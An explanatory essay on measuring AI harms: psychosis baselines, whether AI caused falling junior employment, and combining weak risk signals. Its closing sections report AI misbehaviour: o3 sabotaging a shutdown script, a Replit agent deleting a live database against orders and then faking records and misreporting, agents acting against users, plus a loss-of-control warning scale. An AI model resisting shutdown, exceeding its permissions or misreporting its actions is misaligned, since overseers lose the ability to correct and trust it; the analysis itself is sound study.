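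Even when no old conversations were kept, the old models may still be available to test. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, wrote 157 simulated users in various kinds of crisis and had them talk to 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored all the conversations by the same rules. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2% to 36%.

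This series is consistent, covers a period before anyone thought to keep one, and shows a large improvement. It measures how models respond to people in crisis, but not how many such people there are. A comparison of the worst new model (36%) with the best old one (69%) implies that reinforced delusions would still have fallen by about a third (1.25 × 36 ÷ 69 = 0.65) if the number of users grew by a quarter and the share with delusions or mania stayed the same. That share would have had to rise by more than half to cancel the fall. Real totals could differ considerably, because Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult edge cases.

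### Comparing groups, and outcomes AI should not affect

Psychosis diagnoses were recorded long before chatbots existed. If chatbots cause psychosis, its incidence should have risen more in groups that use them heavily, such as teenagers, than in groups that use them little. This comparison, called difference-in-differences, assumes that incidence in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without chatbots.

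That assumption can be badly wrong. In Ontario, Canada, the yearly incidence of psychotic disorders rose by 60% among people aged 14 to 20 between 1997 and 2023, but was stable or fell among those aged 21 to 50, according to HealthDay's *Incidence of Psychotic Disorders Higher in More Recent Birth Cohorts* (2026). Nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT. A 60% rise over 26 years is about 1.8% a year, so three more years at the same pace would add 5% or 6% among teenagers even if chatbots had no effect. If a researcher found that the teenage rate had risen by 10% since 2023 while the older group's stayed flat, about half of that gap would come from the earlier trend continuing.

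Comparing heavy chatbot users with light ones raises the harder question of why the heavy users chat so much. A study by MIT and OpenAI reported troubling findings about heavy users in March 2025, although some OpenAI staff considered it too small and poorly designed, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Very long chats could worsen mania, but mania also keeps people awake and talkative, so it could just as easily cause the long chats. Following the same people over time would at least show which came first.

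Another approach is to track a control outcome, which chatbots should not affect but which is subject to the other influences on the count. Vanderbilt's third group, patients with delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot, is a promising candidate. Delusions often involve whatever technology is in the news, and doctors who have read about AI psychosis will be more likely to mention AI in their notes. Both influences should increase the third group as well as the first. If cases of AI psychosis rose faster than these other delusions about AI, publicity would be a less convincing explanation.

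This comparison assumes that publicity raises both groups by the same proportion, and that the patients in the third group hadn't used a chatbot. Doctors who become more aware of the problem may start asking about chatbot use, and patients would then move from the third group to the first without any change in their illness. With only 28 patients in each group, the comparison would also be very imprecise.

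### How low must the earlier level have been?

When nobody can recover or estimate the earlier level, an analyst can still work out which levels would imply a rise. Suppose that between a third and all of the users OpenAI flagged really did show signs of psychosis or mania, and that its system caught between half and all of the users who did. The true weekly share in October 2025 was then

0.07% × (share of flags that are right) ÷ (share of real cases caught)

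The lowest possible value is 0.07% × ⅓ ÷ 1, or 0.023%. The highest is 0.07% × 1 ÷ ½, or 0.14%.

| True share in the earlier period | Change by October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Below 0.023% | A rise |
| Between 0.023% and 0.14% | Could be either |
| Above 0.14% | A fall |

The Ontario records give a rough idea of whether those levels are plausible. Of 12.2 million people born between 1960 and 2009, 152,587, or about 1.2%, had a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. (HealthDay reports 0.9%, which doesn't match its own counts.) If ChatGPT's earlier users resembled this group, a rise would be certain only if fewer than about one in 54 people with such a diagnosis had shown signs in conversations with ChatGPT in an average week. A fall would be certain if more than one in nine had. Many people with a diagnosis are well most of the time, and the Ontario figure leaves out mania, so neither seems absurd.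 The share could therefore have risen, fallen or stayed the same by the time of the October estimate.

If clinicians read 100 randomly chosen flagged cases and found that 60% were genuine, give or take ten points, the range for the true share would narrow to between 0.035% and 0.098%. Measuring how many cases the system misses would narrow it further.

The number of people who talk to ChatGPT while in such a state has almost certainly grown, though it is harder to tell whether the share has. When ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users, the share would have had to be eight times as high for the number to be the same.

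### Starting a series now

The simplest substitute is to treat today as the baseline. Earlier changes remain unknown, but repeated surveys can show later ones if each round asks the same questions and chooses people in the same way. RAND has begun to do this for young people's use of chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that estimates of how many people use chatbots for mental health range from about 25% to 50% depending on the survey, so changing surveys between rounds could make use appear to double when it hadn't.

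Surveys are too small to track changes in rare emergencies. If 0.07% of users are affected, a sample of 1,000 would usually contain one case or none. Detecting a 50% rise with reasonable confidence takes about 80 cases in the first period, which means sampling roughly 115,000 users. OpenAI could draw that many at random from a single hour's traffic, but a sample that size would be too expensive for any academic survey.

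### How a baseline gets lost again

OpenAI cautioned that its future measurements may not be comparable with its first ones because its tools will change. The definition of a case is one likely problem. The company's classification also covers milder signs, such as isolated delusions, and including them in a later headline figure would by itself raise the share.

As with a new classifier, the remedy is to use both the old and new definitions for a while. In this invented example, they overlap in January.

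| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| October | 0.070% | not yet in use |
| January | 0.077% | 0.110% |
| April | no longer in use | 0.121% |

Someone who had only the October and April figures would report a rise of 73%. The January overlap shows that the share rose by 10% under the old definition and then by another 10% under the new one, for a total rise of 21% (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21). The rest of the apparent increase comes from the change of definition. This calculation assumes that both definitions would have shown the same growth in every period. That assumption would be wrong if isolated delusions were spreading faster than psychosis, and a longer overlap would help to reveal this.

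A change in the product is harder to correct for, because it can alter what users write. OpenAI wants its models to ask better follow-up questions when someone seems distressed, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. A user who would once have hinted at suicidal thoughts may now state them outright, which would raise the measured share even if no more people were suicidal. The version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 limits conversations on sensitive topics, so it could lower the share by sending distressed teenagers elsewhere. A shift from typing to speech may also affect the share. Most of the current figures come from typed conversations, according to a STAT article excerpted in Information for Practice's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026).

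To measure such effects, a company could give the new version to a random half of its users for a few weeks and keep the rest on the old one. Both halves would have the same mix of people and live through the same news, so any difference in the measured share would come from the product. But if the company has good reason to think the new version is safer, keeping distressed people on the old one is hard to justify. It could instead keep a much smaller group on the old version, or test both versions with simulated users.

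OpenAI has published an overlap of the second kind, though for its models' answers rather than its users' distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on the same tests. In more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the share of answers that met the company's standards rose from 27% to 92%, so unsatisfactory answers fell by 89%. In real traffic, OpenAI estimated that they fell by 65%. The two figures differ because the company built the tests around cases that its models handled badly. Anyone who compared an old test score with a new traffic estimate would therefore misjudge the size of the improvement.

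Researchers can make such comparisons only while the old product still exists. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o, the model most often linked to reported harms. Transluce could still reach it through the developer interface, but not in the ChatGPT app, where different safeguards may have changed its answers. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the test under the conditions that most GPT-4o users had.

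## How much of a rise can be blamed on AI when other causes were at work?

Even a perfect baseline would not show what caused a change. Suppose a region's hospitals admit 150 people for psychosis in a year when earlier records led them to expect 100. Chatbots might account for the 50 extra patients, but so might a new street drug or doctors diagnosing psychosis more readily. Even if chatbots did cause all 50 extra cases, it would be hard to tell those patients from the other 100.

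Two probabilities determine the attributable fraction:

attributable fraction = 1 − p₀ ÷ p₁

Here p₁ is the probability of the event as things are, and p₀ is what it would have been without the cause. For the hospitals, the fraction is 1 − 100 ÷ 150, or one third.

The difficult part is p₀, which describes what would have happened if only the one cause had been missing and everything else had changed as it did. It therefore often differs from the baseline. If the street drug alone would have raised admissions to 130, the fraction attributable to the chatbots is 13% instead of 33%.

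### Heatwaves and lawsuits

Climate scientists use this fraction for single events. In *Liability for Climate Change* (2003), the physicist Myles Allen asked whether anyone could sue over damage from the weather. Nobody can trace a single flood to greenhouse gases, since rivers also flooded before industrial emissions began. Allen answered that if past emissions had made a flood ten times as likely, 90% of the damage could be attributed to them (1 − 1 ÷ 10).

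Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Allen applied the idea to that summer's heat in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003* (2004). They used a climate model to simulate Europe with and without human influence, and compared how often each version had a summer hotter than a threshold that only 2003 had passed since records began in 1851. They were more than 90% confident that human influence had at least doubled the risk of such a summer, which makes the attributable fraction at least one half.

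That figure matters in civil court, where claimants usually have to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true. If a cause more than doubles a risk, more than half of the cases among people exposed to it are excess cases, so any one claimant's case is probably among them. In 1995, a US federal appeals court used this reasoning in a lawsuit over Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, and required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

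Applied strictly, the rule means that either every claimant wins or none does. If 100 cases were expected and 150 occur, all 150 claimants lose, although the product harmed 50 of them. If 210 occur, all 210 claimants win, including the 100 who would have fallen ill anyway.

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised a deeper objection in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988): a cause can play a part in far more cases than the excess includes. Imagine that 150 analysts have lost their jobs by the end of 2026, and that 100 of them would have done so without AI. The excess is 50. But suppose 40 of the other 100 lost their jobs to AI in 2024 and would otherwise have lost them in a merger in 2026. They add nothing to the excess at the end of 2026, although each lost two years' pay because of AI. AI played a part in 90 of the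 150 losses, or 60%, while the attributable fraction is 50 out of 150, or 33%.

The excess also undercounts the people harmed by a cause if that cause protects others. So even with the right p₀, the attributable fraction is a minimum for the probability that the cause played a part in a given case. Counts alone can't show how far the true probability is above that minimum.

The shares of a rise attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. Suppose an employer cuts a trainee post, and would have done so only if both its staff worked from home and an AI tool could do the trainee's tasks. Removing either cause would have saved the post, so all of the loss is attributed to each.

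### Standing in for a world without AI

Stott and colleagues could use a physical model to simulate the climate without human influence, but economists have no comparable model of the labour market without ChatGPT. They have to estimate p₀, the probability of the same outcome without ChatGPT, another way.

The simplest comparison is with the period before AI was in use. A rise that began before a possible cause existed is hard to blame on that cause, so timing helps rule out explanations. Timing is much worse at confirming them, because anything else that started in the same months fits equally well. Ruling out a cause is also less reliable when people plan ahead. For example, an employer who expects AI to do a trainee's work next year may stop hiring trainees now.

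Another approach is to look for a dose-response relationship. If AI causes a harm, groups more exposed to AI should suffer more of it. This test fails when another cause rises with exposure. For example, people who carry matches get more lung cancer than people who don't, and those who carry the most matches probably get the most, but only because they smoke more.

Difference-in-differences, which the Ontario psychosis records showed going wrong, subtracts one group's change from another's:

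estimated effect = change in exposed group − change in comparison group

If employment falls from 100 to 95 in jobs exposed to AI and rises from 100 to 105 in other jobs, the estimated effect of AI on exposed jobs is −10. This estimate uses the growth in other jobs to predict how exposed jobs would have changed without AI. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI (parallel trends) and that AI didn't affect employment in the other jobs. Suppose neither group would have changed without AI, and AI moved five workers from exposed jobs into the others. The estimate would still be −10, although the exposed jobs lost five workers and nobody is out of work.

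Analysts can also check a control outcome. For young people's jobs, the obvious one is the employment of older workers in the same occupations. If a downturn in software had cut young programmers' jobs, it should have cut older programmers' jobs too. But a downturn may affect the two groups differently, because a hiring freeze keeps recent graduates from getting jobs without removing people who already have them.

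### The 19% gap

The dispute over young workers involves all of these tests. It began with a payroll study, since updated to June 2026 in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The data come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms, and cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, according to ratings made with GPT-4.

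Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations. In the other three it grew by about 10%. Had the exposed jobs kept pace, their index would stand at 110 instead of 89:

1 − 89 ÷ 110 = 19%

This gap is like an attributable fraction, except that it measures missing jobs instead of extra events. It would equal AI's effect only if, without AI, the exposed jobs would have changed exactly as the less exposed ones did. The researchers call the gap descriptive and do not claim that AI caused it.

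At first sight, the control outcome supports AI as a cause of the gap for young workers, because experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The gap for young workers came from reduced hiring, while the rate at which they left their jobs fell.

Some evidence also suggests a dose-response relationship. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to sort occupations by whether AI mostly takes over tasks or mostly assists workers. For each standard deviation increase in automating use, young people's employment grew about 10 percentage points less, while assisting use had no clear effect. The link with automation weakened steadily with age. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations also fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most.

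The evidence from the states is weak, since those states may well also have the most technology firms and remote jobs. The automation pattern is harder to attribute to other causes. But tasks that people can hand over entirely to Claude are probably also routine and easy to specify, and firms could have cut such work for other reasons, for example because they moved it abroad.

A dose-response comparison over time gives less support to AI as the cause. The gap was 15% in July 2025, having grown by about 0.47 points a month until then, and it grew by about 0.36 points a month over the next eleven months. It did not widen any faster in that last year, even though AI systems improved a great deal. Perhaps firms are slow to change their hiring plans, or perhaps something other than AI caused much of the early growth.

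The gap may also be much smaller outside ADP's client firms. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, employment of young workers grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, with a 95% range from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. In the payroll data, the gap was 13.2 points over the same period. The two sources agree on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree mainly on education, health and public administration, where the survey found that exposed jobs had grown faster. Changes to the survey's population weights explain part of the difference, but young people may also have found exposed jobs with employers that ADP's sample doesn't cover.

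Results from another government source are closer to the payroll results. Tucker (2026), in *You’re (not) Hired*, used records that match employees to employers and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed industries and states over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Hiring dropped immediately, which is odd if AI was the cause, because few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks.

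### Interest rates and the pandemic boom

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and had raised them by more than five percentage points by the summer of 2023 (Axios, *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI*, 2026). In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet consider this the most plausible cause of the decline. They argue that employment in AI-exposed work began falling months before anyone could use ChatGPT.

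*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026) was the original authors' reply. Exposed occupations tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than others, because the most sensitive include construction, where AI can do little. In the August update, holding that sensitivity constant only reduced the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 17.9 points to 17.8. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

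The continued widening is a better argument than the sensitivity estimates, which come from before 2020, mostly reflect industries that make goods, and don't separate young workers from old. Those estimates could easily miss a software firm that stopped hiring graduates in 2022 because it could no longer borrow cheaply.

When the authors compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of any shock that hits the whole firm, the decline became significant only in 2024. They accept that the earlier losses were probably due at least partly to other causes. The 2024 date is itself uncertain, because the within-firm estimates became more sensitive to the choice of method after the authors improved their data processing.

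The pandemic complicates the timing further. Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well in 2020, when office staff could work from home and waiters couldn't. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the earlier rise by about November 2022. The remaining 17 or so took relative employment below its 2018 and 2019 level, where the decline should have stopped if it were only a return to normal.

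The Harvard economist David Deming told public radio that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release (OPB, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026). His newsletter post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (2026) reports that the junior share of new hires in four countries was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT was released, and 8 to 11 points below by 2025. Roughly half of the fall therefore came before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused that half, and Deming suspects remote work instead.

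### Remote work

Remote work makes junior employees a worse investment because they get less help from experienced colleagues, learn more slowly and are harder to supervise. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that researchers have mistaken this effect for an effect of AI, because AI and remote work affect the same jobs. The paper's rankings of 683 occupations by exposure to AI and by exposure to remote work had a correlation of 0.77.

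In an invented example of how the confusion arises, remote work cuts junior hiring by 10% in 100 occupations, and AI has no effect.

| | Little remote work | Much remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Low AI exposure | 40 occupations, no change | 10 occupations, −10% |
| High AI exposure | 10 occupations, no change | 40 occupations, −10% |

Comparing occupations within each column, where remote work is the same, correctly shows that AI caused none of the loss. Without that comparison, AI seems to account for six percentage points, because occupations with high AI exposure lose 8% on average and those with low exposure lose 2%. The within-column comparison depends heavily on the 20 occupations that are high on one measure and low on the other.

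Lambert and Schindler made this kind of comparison using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they estimated the effects separately, a two-standard-deviation increase in exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they estimated the effects together, the remote work effect stayed about the same, but the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

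When two causes overlap this much, a statistical comparison tends to favor the one that is measured better. The remote-work measure counts job advertisements that offered remote work in 2021 and 2022, whereas the AI measure is a language model's estimate of which tasks AI could speed up. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and found that the AI measure would have to be implausibly inaccurate to explain their result. They also compared employers with similar exposure to both technologies and found that the ones that had advertised remote jobs later hired a smaller share of juniors. They had no comparable data on which employers had adopted AI.

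Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the same remote-work measure in their payroll data, and the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The disagreement therefore probably comes from differences in the data. The payroll records contain workers' ages, while in Lambert and Schindler's hiring data, drawn mostly from LinkedIn, seniority is inferred from job titles and work histories. If firms gave the same 24-year-olds more senior titles, junior hiring would appear to fall in the hiring data but not in the payroll records.

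The most informative jobs are those exposed to AI or remote work but not both. Bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists are exposed to AI but can't easily work from home. In the payroll data, employment of young people also weakened in the more AI-exposed of these non-remote jobs, which remote work can't readily explain. Deming draws the opposite conclusion from Lambert and Schindler's data: junior hiring fell more in jobs such as law, where remote work is relatively more important, than in jobs such as reception work. Few occupations have only one of the two exposures, so this comparison is less precise than one might expect from millions of records.

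Other studies suggest that remote work is the more likely cause. Temple University (2026) describes research by its economist Joshua Mask, who found lower pay among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler cite an estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since 2019. This is also an attributable fraction, so AI's share could be more than the other 36%. Firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt AI later, so some jobs may have disappeared only because of both, and those jobs would count towards both shares.

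### Why graduate unemployment did not jump

If AI is taking graduates' jobs, more graduates should be looking for work. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment Among Recent College Graduates*, tested this with a monthly government survey. They reasoned that 2026 might be the first year when enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in June, July or August compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't searching raised the rate by almost two percentage points, but that broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

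This is good evidence against a sudden collapse but weaker evidence against a smaller effect, because surveys contain few recent graduates. The New York Fed put their unemployment rate at 5.7% in June. If a survey reached 1,500 of them each summer, the rate would have to rise by about 1.7 percentage points in a year for the change to be statistically significant.

Unemployment also measures something different from the payroll gap. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a warehouse adds to the gap but not to unemployment, and she may have taken the job from someone without a degree. That possibility weakens an argument in the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, which points out that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, although those without are much less exposed to AI. The rise in both groups does suggest a general problem, but AI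 could have contributed if displaced graduates took jobs from people without degrees.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a study of 110 economies in which job advertisements in AI-exposed occupations fell after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. It also cites a study of Germany that found no significant link between AI exposure and young people's employment after accounting for remote work and the recession.

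Rost and Stephany ran their own experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms. They asked each manager to imagine needing more staff, either for standardised tasks or for complex ones that require judgement. Managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale when the tasks were complex. Each manager saw a randomly chosen version, so remote work and interest rates can't explain the difference. But the experiment measured what managers would consider doing, not how many jobs they had already cut.

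### What separates the explanations

Much of the evidence people cite to blame a rise on AI would look the same if AI had not contributed to it. The last four observations in the table are more useful.

| Observation | AI | Remote work | Interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring fell, but departures did not rise | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Experienced workers in the same jobs were mostly unaffected | Fits | Fits | Fits |
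| Junior hiring was falling before ChatGPT | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
| The gap kept widening after interest rates peaked | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Losses were greatest where people use AI to automate tasks | Fits | Not predicted | Not predicted |
| The AI link mostly disappears when remote work is held constant (hiring data only) | Fits poorly | Fits | Not predicted |

Education is a fourth possible explanation, and holding it constant reduces the payroll gap more than holding any of the other three constant. Students who lost months of teaching to the pandemic may have graduated with weaker skills, and graduates are concentrated in jobs exposed to AI. The table shows how the payroll gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues hold each rival cause constant.

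| Held constant | Gap for ages 22–25 (points) | 95% range | Share of the original gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 10.8 to 25.0 | 100% |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | 17.8 | 9.8 to 25.8 | 99% |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 6.2 to 24.2 | 85% |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | −1.3 to 19.5 | 51% |
| All three | 8.0 | −3.2 to 19.2 | 45% |

The 45% of the gap that remains in the last row is AI's share only if the three measures captured every other cause and none of AI's own effect. The education measure probably captured some of AI's effect. Language models are good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so AI may have hurt jobs that require degrees, and holding education constant would then remove part of that effect. Weaker graduates can't be the whole explanation, because even among occupations that few graduates enter, young people lost ground in the more exposed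 ones. But a cause that nobody measured could account for some of the remaining 8 points. Even without these problems, the estimate would be imprecise, because the 95% range in the last row includes both zero and the entire original gap.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether AI is the cause and say they "cannot yet answer that question definitively". AI probably didn't cause the whole 19%, because they attribute some of the early decline to other things. But a share of zero is hard to reconcile with losses that are concentrated where people use AI to automate work. Any percentage in between would mostly depend on which dataset researchers chose and what they held constant. It would also apply only to the gap in the payroll data, not to job losses nationwide, because the national survey found a far smaller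 gap.

The share for one disappointed applicant is different again. The same public-radio story, also carried by KERA News as *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), describes a 21-year-old engineering graduate who had sent about 450 applications and had 19 interviews without an offer. Suppose half of the graduates like her would normally have found a job exposed to AI, and that openings fell by 19%, all because of AI. Failures then rise from 50% to 59.5%, and the attributable fraction is only 16%. If 90% would normally have succeeded, failures rise from 10% to 27%, and the fraction is 63%, enough to pass the courts' test. But if AI caused only half of the fall in openings, that fraction drops to about 32%.

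## How are weak signals combined, and when do they justify action?

Someone deciding whether to restrict coding agents usually has several weak pieces of evidence rather than one good dataset, such as a rising count of incidents without knowing how much the agents were used, one company's comparison of two models, and a survey of worried experts. None of these would settle the question alone, but they can use probability theory to combine them and then calculate how strong the combined evidence must be to justify acting.

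### Odds and likelihood ratios

A signal is strong evidence of a rising risk if it would be common when the risk is rising and rare when it isn't. Its likelihood ratio measures this:

likelihood ratio = probability of the signal if the risk is rising ÷ probability of the signal if it isn't

To combine several independent signals, analysts convert the starting probability that the risk is rising into odds, then multiply the odds by a ratio for each signal. The ratio is how many times as likely the signal is if the risk is rising as if it is not. For example, a starting probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. Five independent signals, each with a ratio of 2, multiply those odds by 2 to the power 5, or 32. The new odds are 32 to 9, which is a probability of 32 ÷ 41, or about 78%.

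Now suppose all five signals trace back to one press story. Once the story is out, the other four would appear whether or not the risk was rising, so each has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. The odds are then 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. Two separate origins would give 31%, and three would give 47%.

Many signals are only partly independent. For example, reporters at each of five newspapers might have a 40% chance of finding a story if the risk were rising and a 20% chance if not. If the first newspaper runs the story, each of the other four copies it half the time and otherwise relies on its own reporters. Each of the four would then have a 70% chance (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) of carrying the story if the risk were rising and a 60% chance if not, a ratio of only 1.17. All five stories together would raise the probability that the risk is rising from 10% to 29%, much closer to the result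 for one story than for five independent stories.

The starting probability also matters. Someone who began at 30% would end at 93% after five independent signals, so two people who agree on all the evidence can still reach different conclusions. They should at least state their starting probabilities.

### Tracing signals to a common origin

Someone collecting signs of rising risk can easily mistake one signal for several. Four news stories in three languages and an entry in the OECD's monitor reported a record month for AI agents acting against their users, but all five depended on the Loss of Control Observatory's search of X.

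A useful test of whether two signals are independent is whether the second would have appeared without the first. Applying it requires a record of which event each signal describes, who first noticed the event, what tool they used and why they were looking. Two signals that share any of these are probably not fully independent.

For example, OpenAI, METR and another research group each published a report on the attack on Hugging Face. Together, the reports make it nearly certain that the attack happened and give a good idea of how it happened. But they all describe the same attack, so they shouldn't count as three signs that such attacks are becoming more common.

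Separate events can also share a cause. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company discusses incidents in which Anthropic's models reached real organisations during tests. The models were told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. Several intrusions that result from one such mistake are closer to one signal than to several.

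The same article lists about 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026, and its author's own tally is over 80. Disclosures from four companies would normally be better evidence than disclosures from one. But if publicity about Hugging Face led all four to search their old logs, that publicity explains the timing of their disclosures, even though the incidents had separate origins.

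### Listing the expected signs in advance

American intelligence agencies faced a similar problem during the Cold War, when a Soviet troop movement might be an exercise or the start of an invasion. In a practice called "indications and warning", they decided in advance what an enemy would do before attacking, then watched for those actions. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) distinguishes an indicator, which is something to watch for, from an indication, which is evidence that it is happening.

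Listing the expected signs in advance helps analysts notice which ones are missing. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% probability that the risk is rising and lists 20 independent signs, each with a 40% chance of appearing if it is and a 20% chance if not. Five appear. Counting only those five raises the probability to 78%. But each of the 15 absent signs is evidence against a rise, with a likelihood ratio of 0.75 (60% ÷ 80%). Counting all 20 lowers the probability from 10% to about 5%. Five signs is closer to the four or so expected if the risk is steady than to the eight or so expected if it is rising.

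The best-known procedure for comparing explanations is the "analysis of competing hypotheses", which Richards Heuer described in a chapter of the same name in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts with different perspectives first suggest hypotheses, because people are poor at thinking of them all. They then list the evidence and arguments, and make a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. For each piece of evidence, they consider its "diagnosticity", meaning how well it separates the hypotheses. According to Dhami and colleagues (2019), intelligence agencies adopted techniques like this to avoid bias after failures such as the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons.

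This invented example adds likelihood ratios to the same kind of table. It compares the hypothesis that agents are becoming less obedient with the hypothesis that people are only using them more. The percentages are the chances, under each hypothesis, of what the analyst observed, including the absence of an expected sign.

| Sign | Observed? | If agents are less obedient | If agents are only used more | Likelihood ratio |
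|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents doubled | Yes | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| The newest model broke more instructions than the old one on identical tasks | Yes | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| Serious incidents became a larger share of the total | Yes | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Blocked commands per 1,000 tasks rose | No | 30% | 80% | 0.375 |

The doubled count is the most striking sign, but it doesn't help distinguish the two hypotheses because it is equally likely under both. The identical-task test is the most useful sign. Multiplying the four ratios gives 2.25, which raises a starting probability of 10% to 20%. Leaving out the blocked commands would give 40% instead.

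Heuer's method favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. In this table, one sign counts clearly against each hypothesis, so a simple tally would be a tie. Multiplying the ratios is better because it accounts for the strength of each sign and the analyst's starting probability. However, people usually have to guess the percentages. If the 15% in the second row were really 30%, the final probability would be 11% instead of 20%. The table also leaves out other hypotheses. For instance, a change in which incidents users report could explain the larger share of serious ones.

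Much of the argument over the Hugging Face attack concerns evidence that fits competing explanations. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world. Debjani Ghosh, a fellow at the Indian government's policy think tank, replied that the agents had done exactly what their training rewarded and that people had set the wrong boundaries, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI agents not proof AI is 'out of control', need stronger guardrails*. Both explanations predict the attack, but they predict different behaviour after OpenAI corrects the rewards and boundaries. Similar behaviour in later models would therefore be much more informative than further details of the July attack.

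Laboratory tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, came closer to separating two explanations of this kind. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe how OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. The model might have been resisting shutdown, or it might have assumed that finishing its task mattered more. If it had only misunderstood, telling it clearly that shutdown took priority should have ended the sabotage. In follow-up tests with clearer instructions, sabotage became less common, but some models still did it. Misunderstanding therefore probably explains only part of the behaviour.

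### A warning scale for loss of control

In their report, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapt indications and warning to AI. They define loss of control as a state in which an AI system has gone so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can't prevent, contain or undo the unwanted results. They developed the framework through four closed meetings in 2025 with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, along with interviews and two simulated crises.

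It has seven indicators. Three of them, scheming, deception and manipulation, involve misleading or exploiting people. Self-preservation means resisting shutdown or correction, and unauthorised resource acquisition means taking access or permissions that nobody granted. Drift is the gradual loss of safe behaviour after release. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that only happened to match the intended one in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end.

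The indicators feed into a scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent incidents across different uses; two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
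| 5, emergency | Control has failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring at scale |

The criteria are loose enough for one incident to fit two very different levels. In 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database while under orders to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that the deletion couldn't be reversed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the case isolated, which suggests Level 2. But they also see deception, concealment, self-preservation and scheming in it, and the data loss was a measurable harm. If meeting any one of the Level 4 criteria is enough, the world reached "severe" before the framework was published, but it may not have if all of them are necessary.

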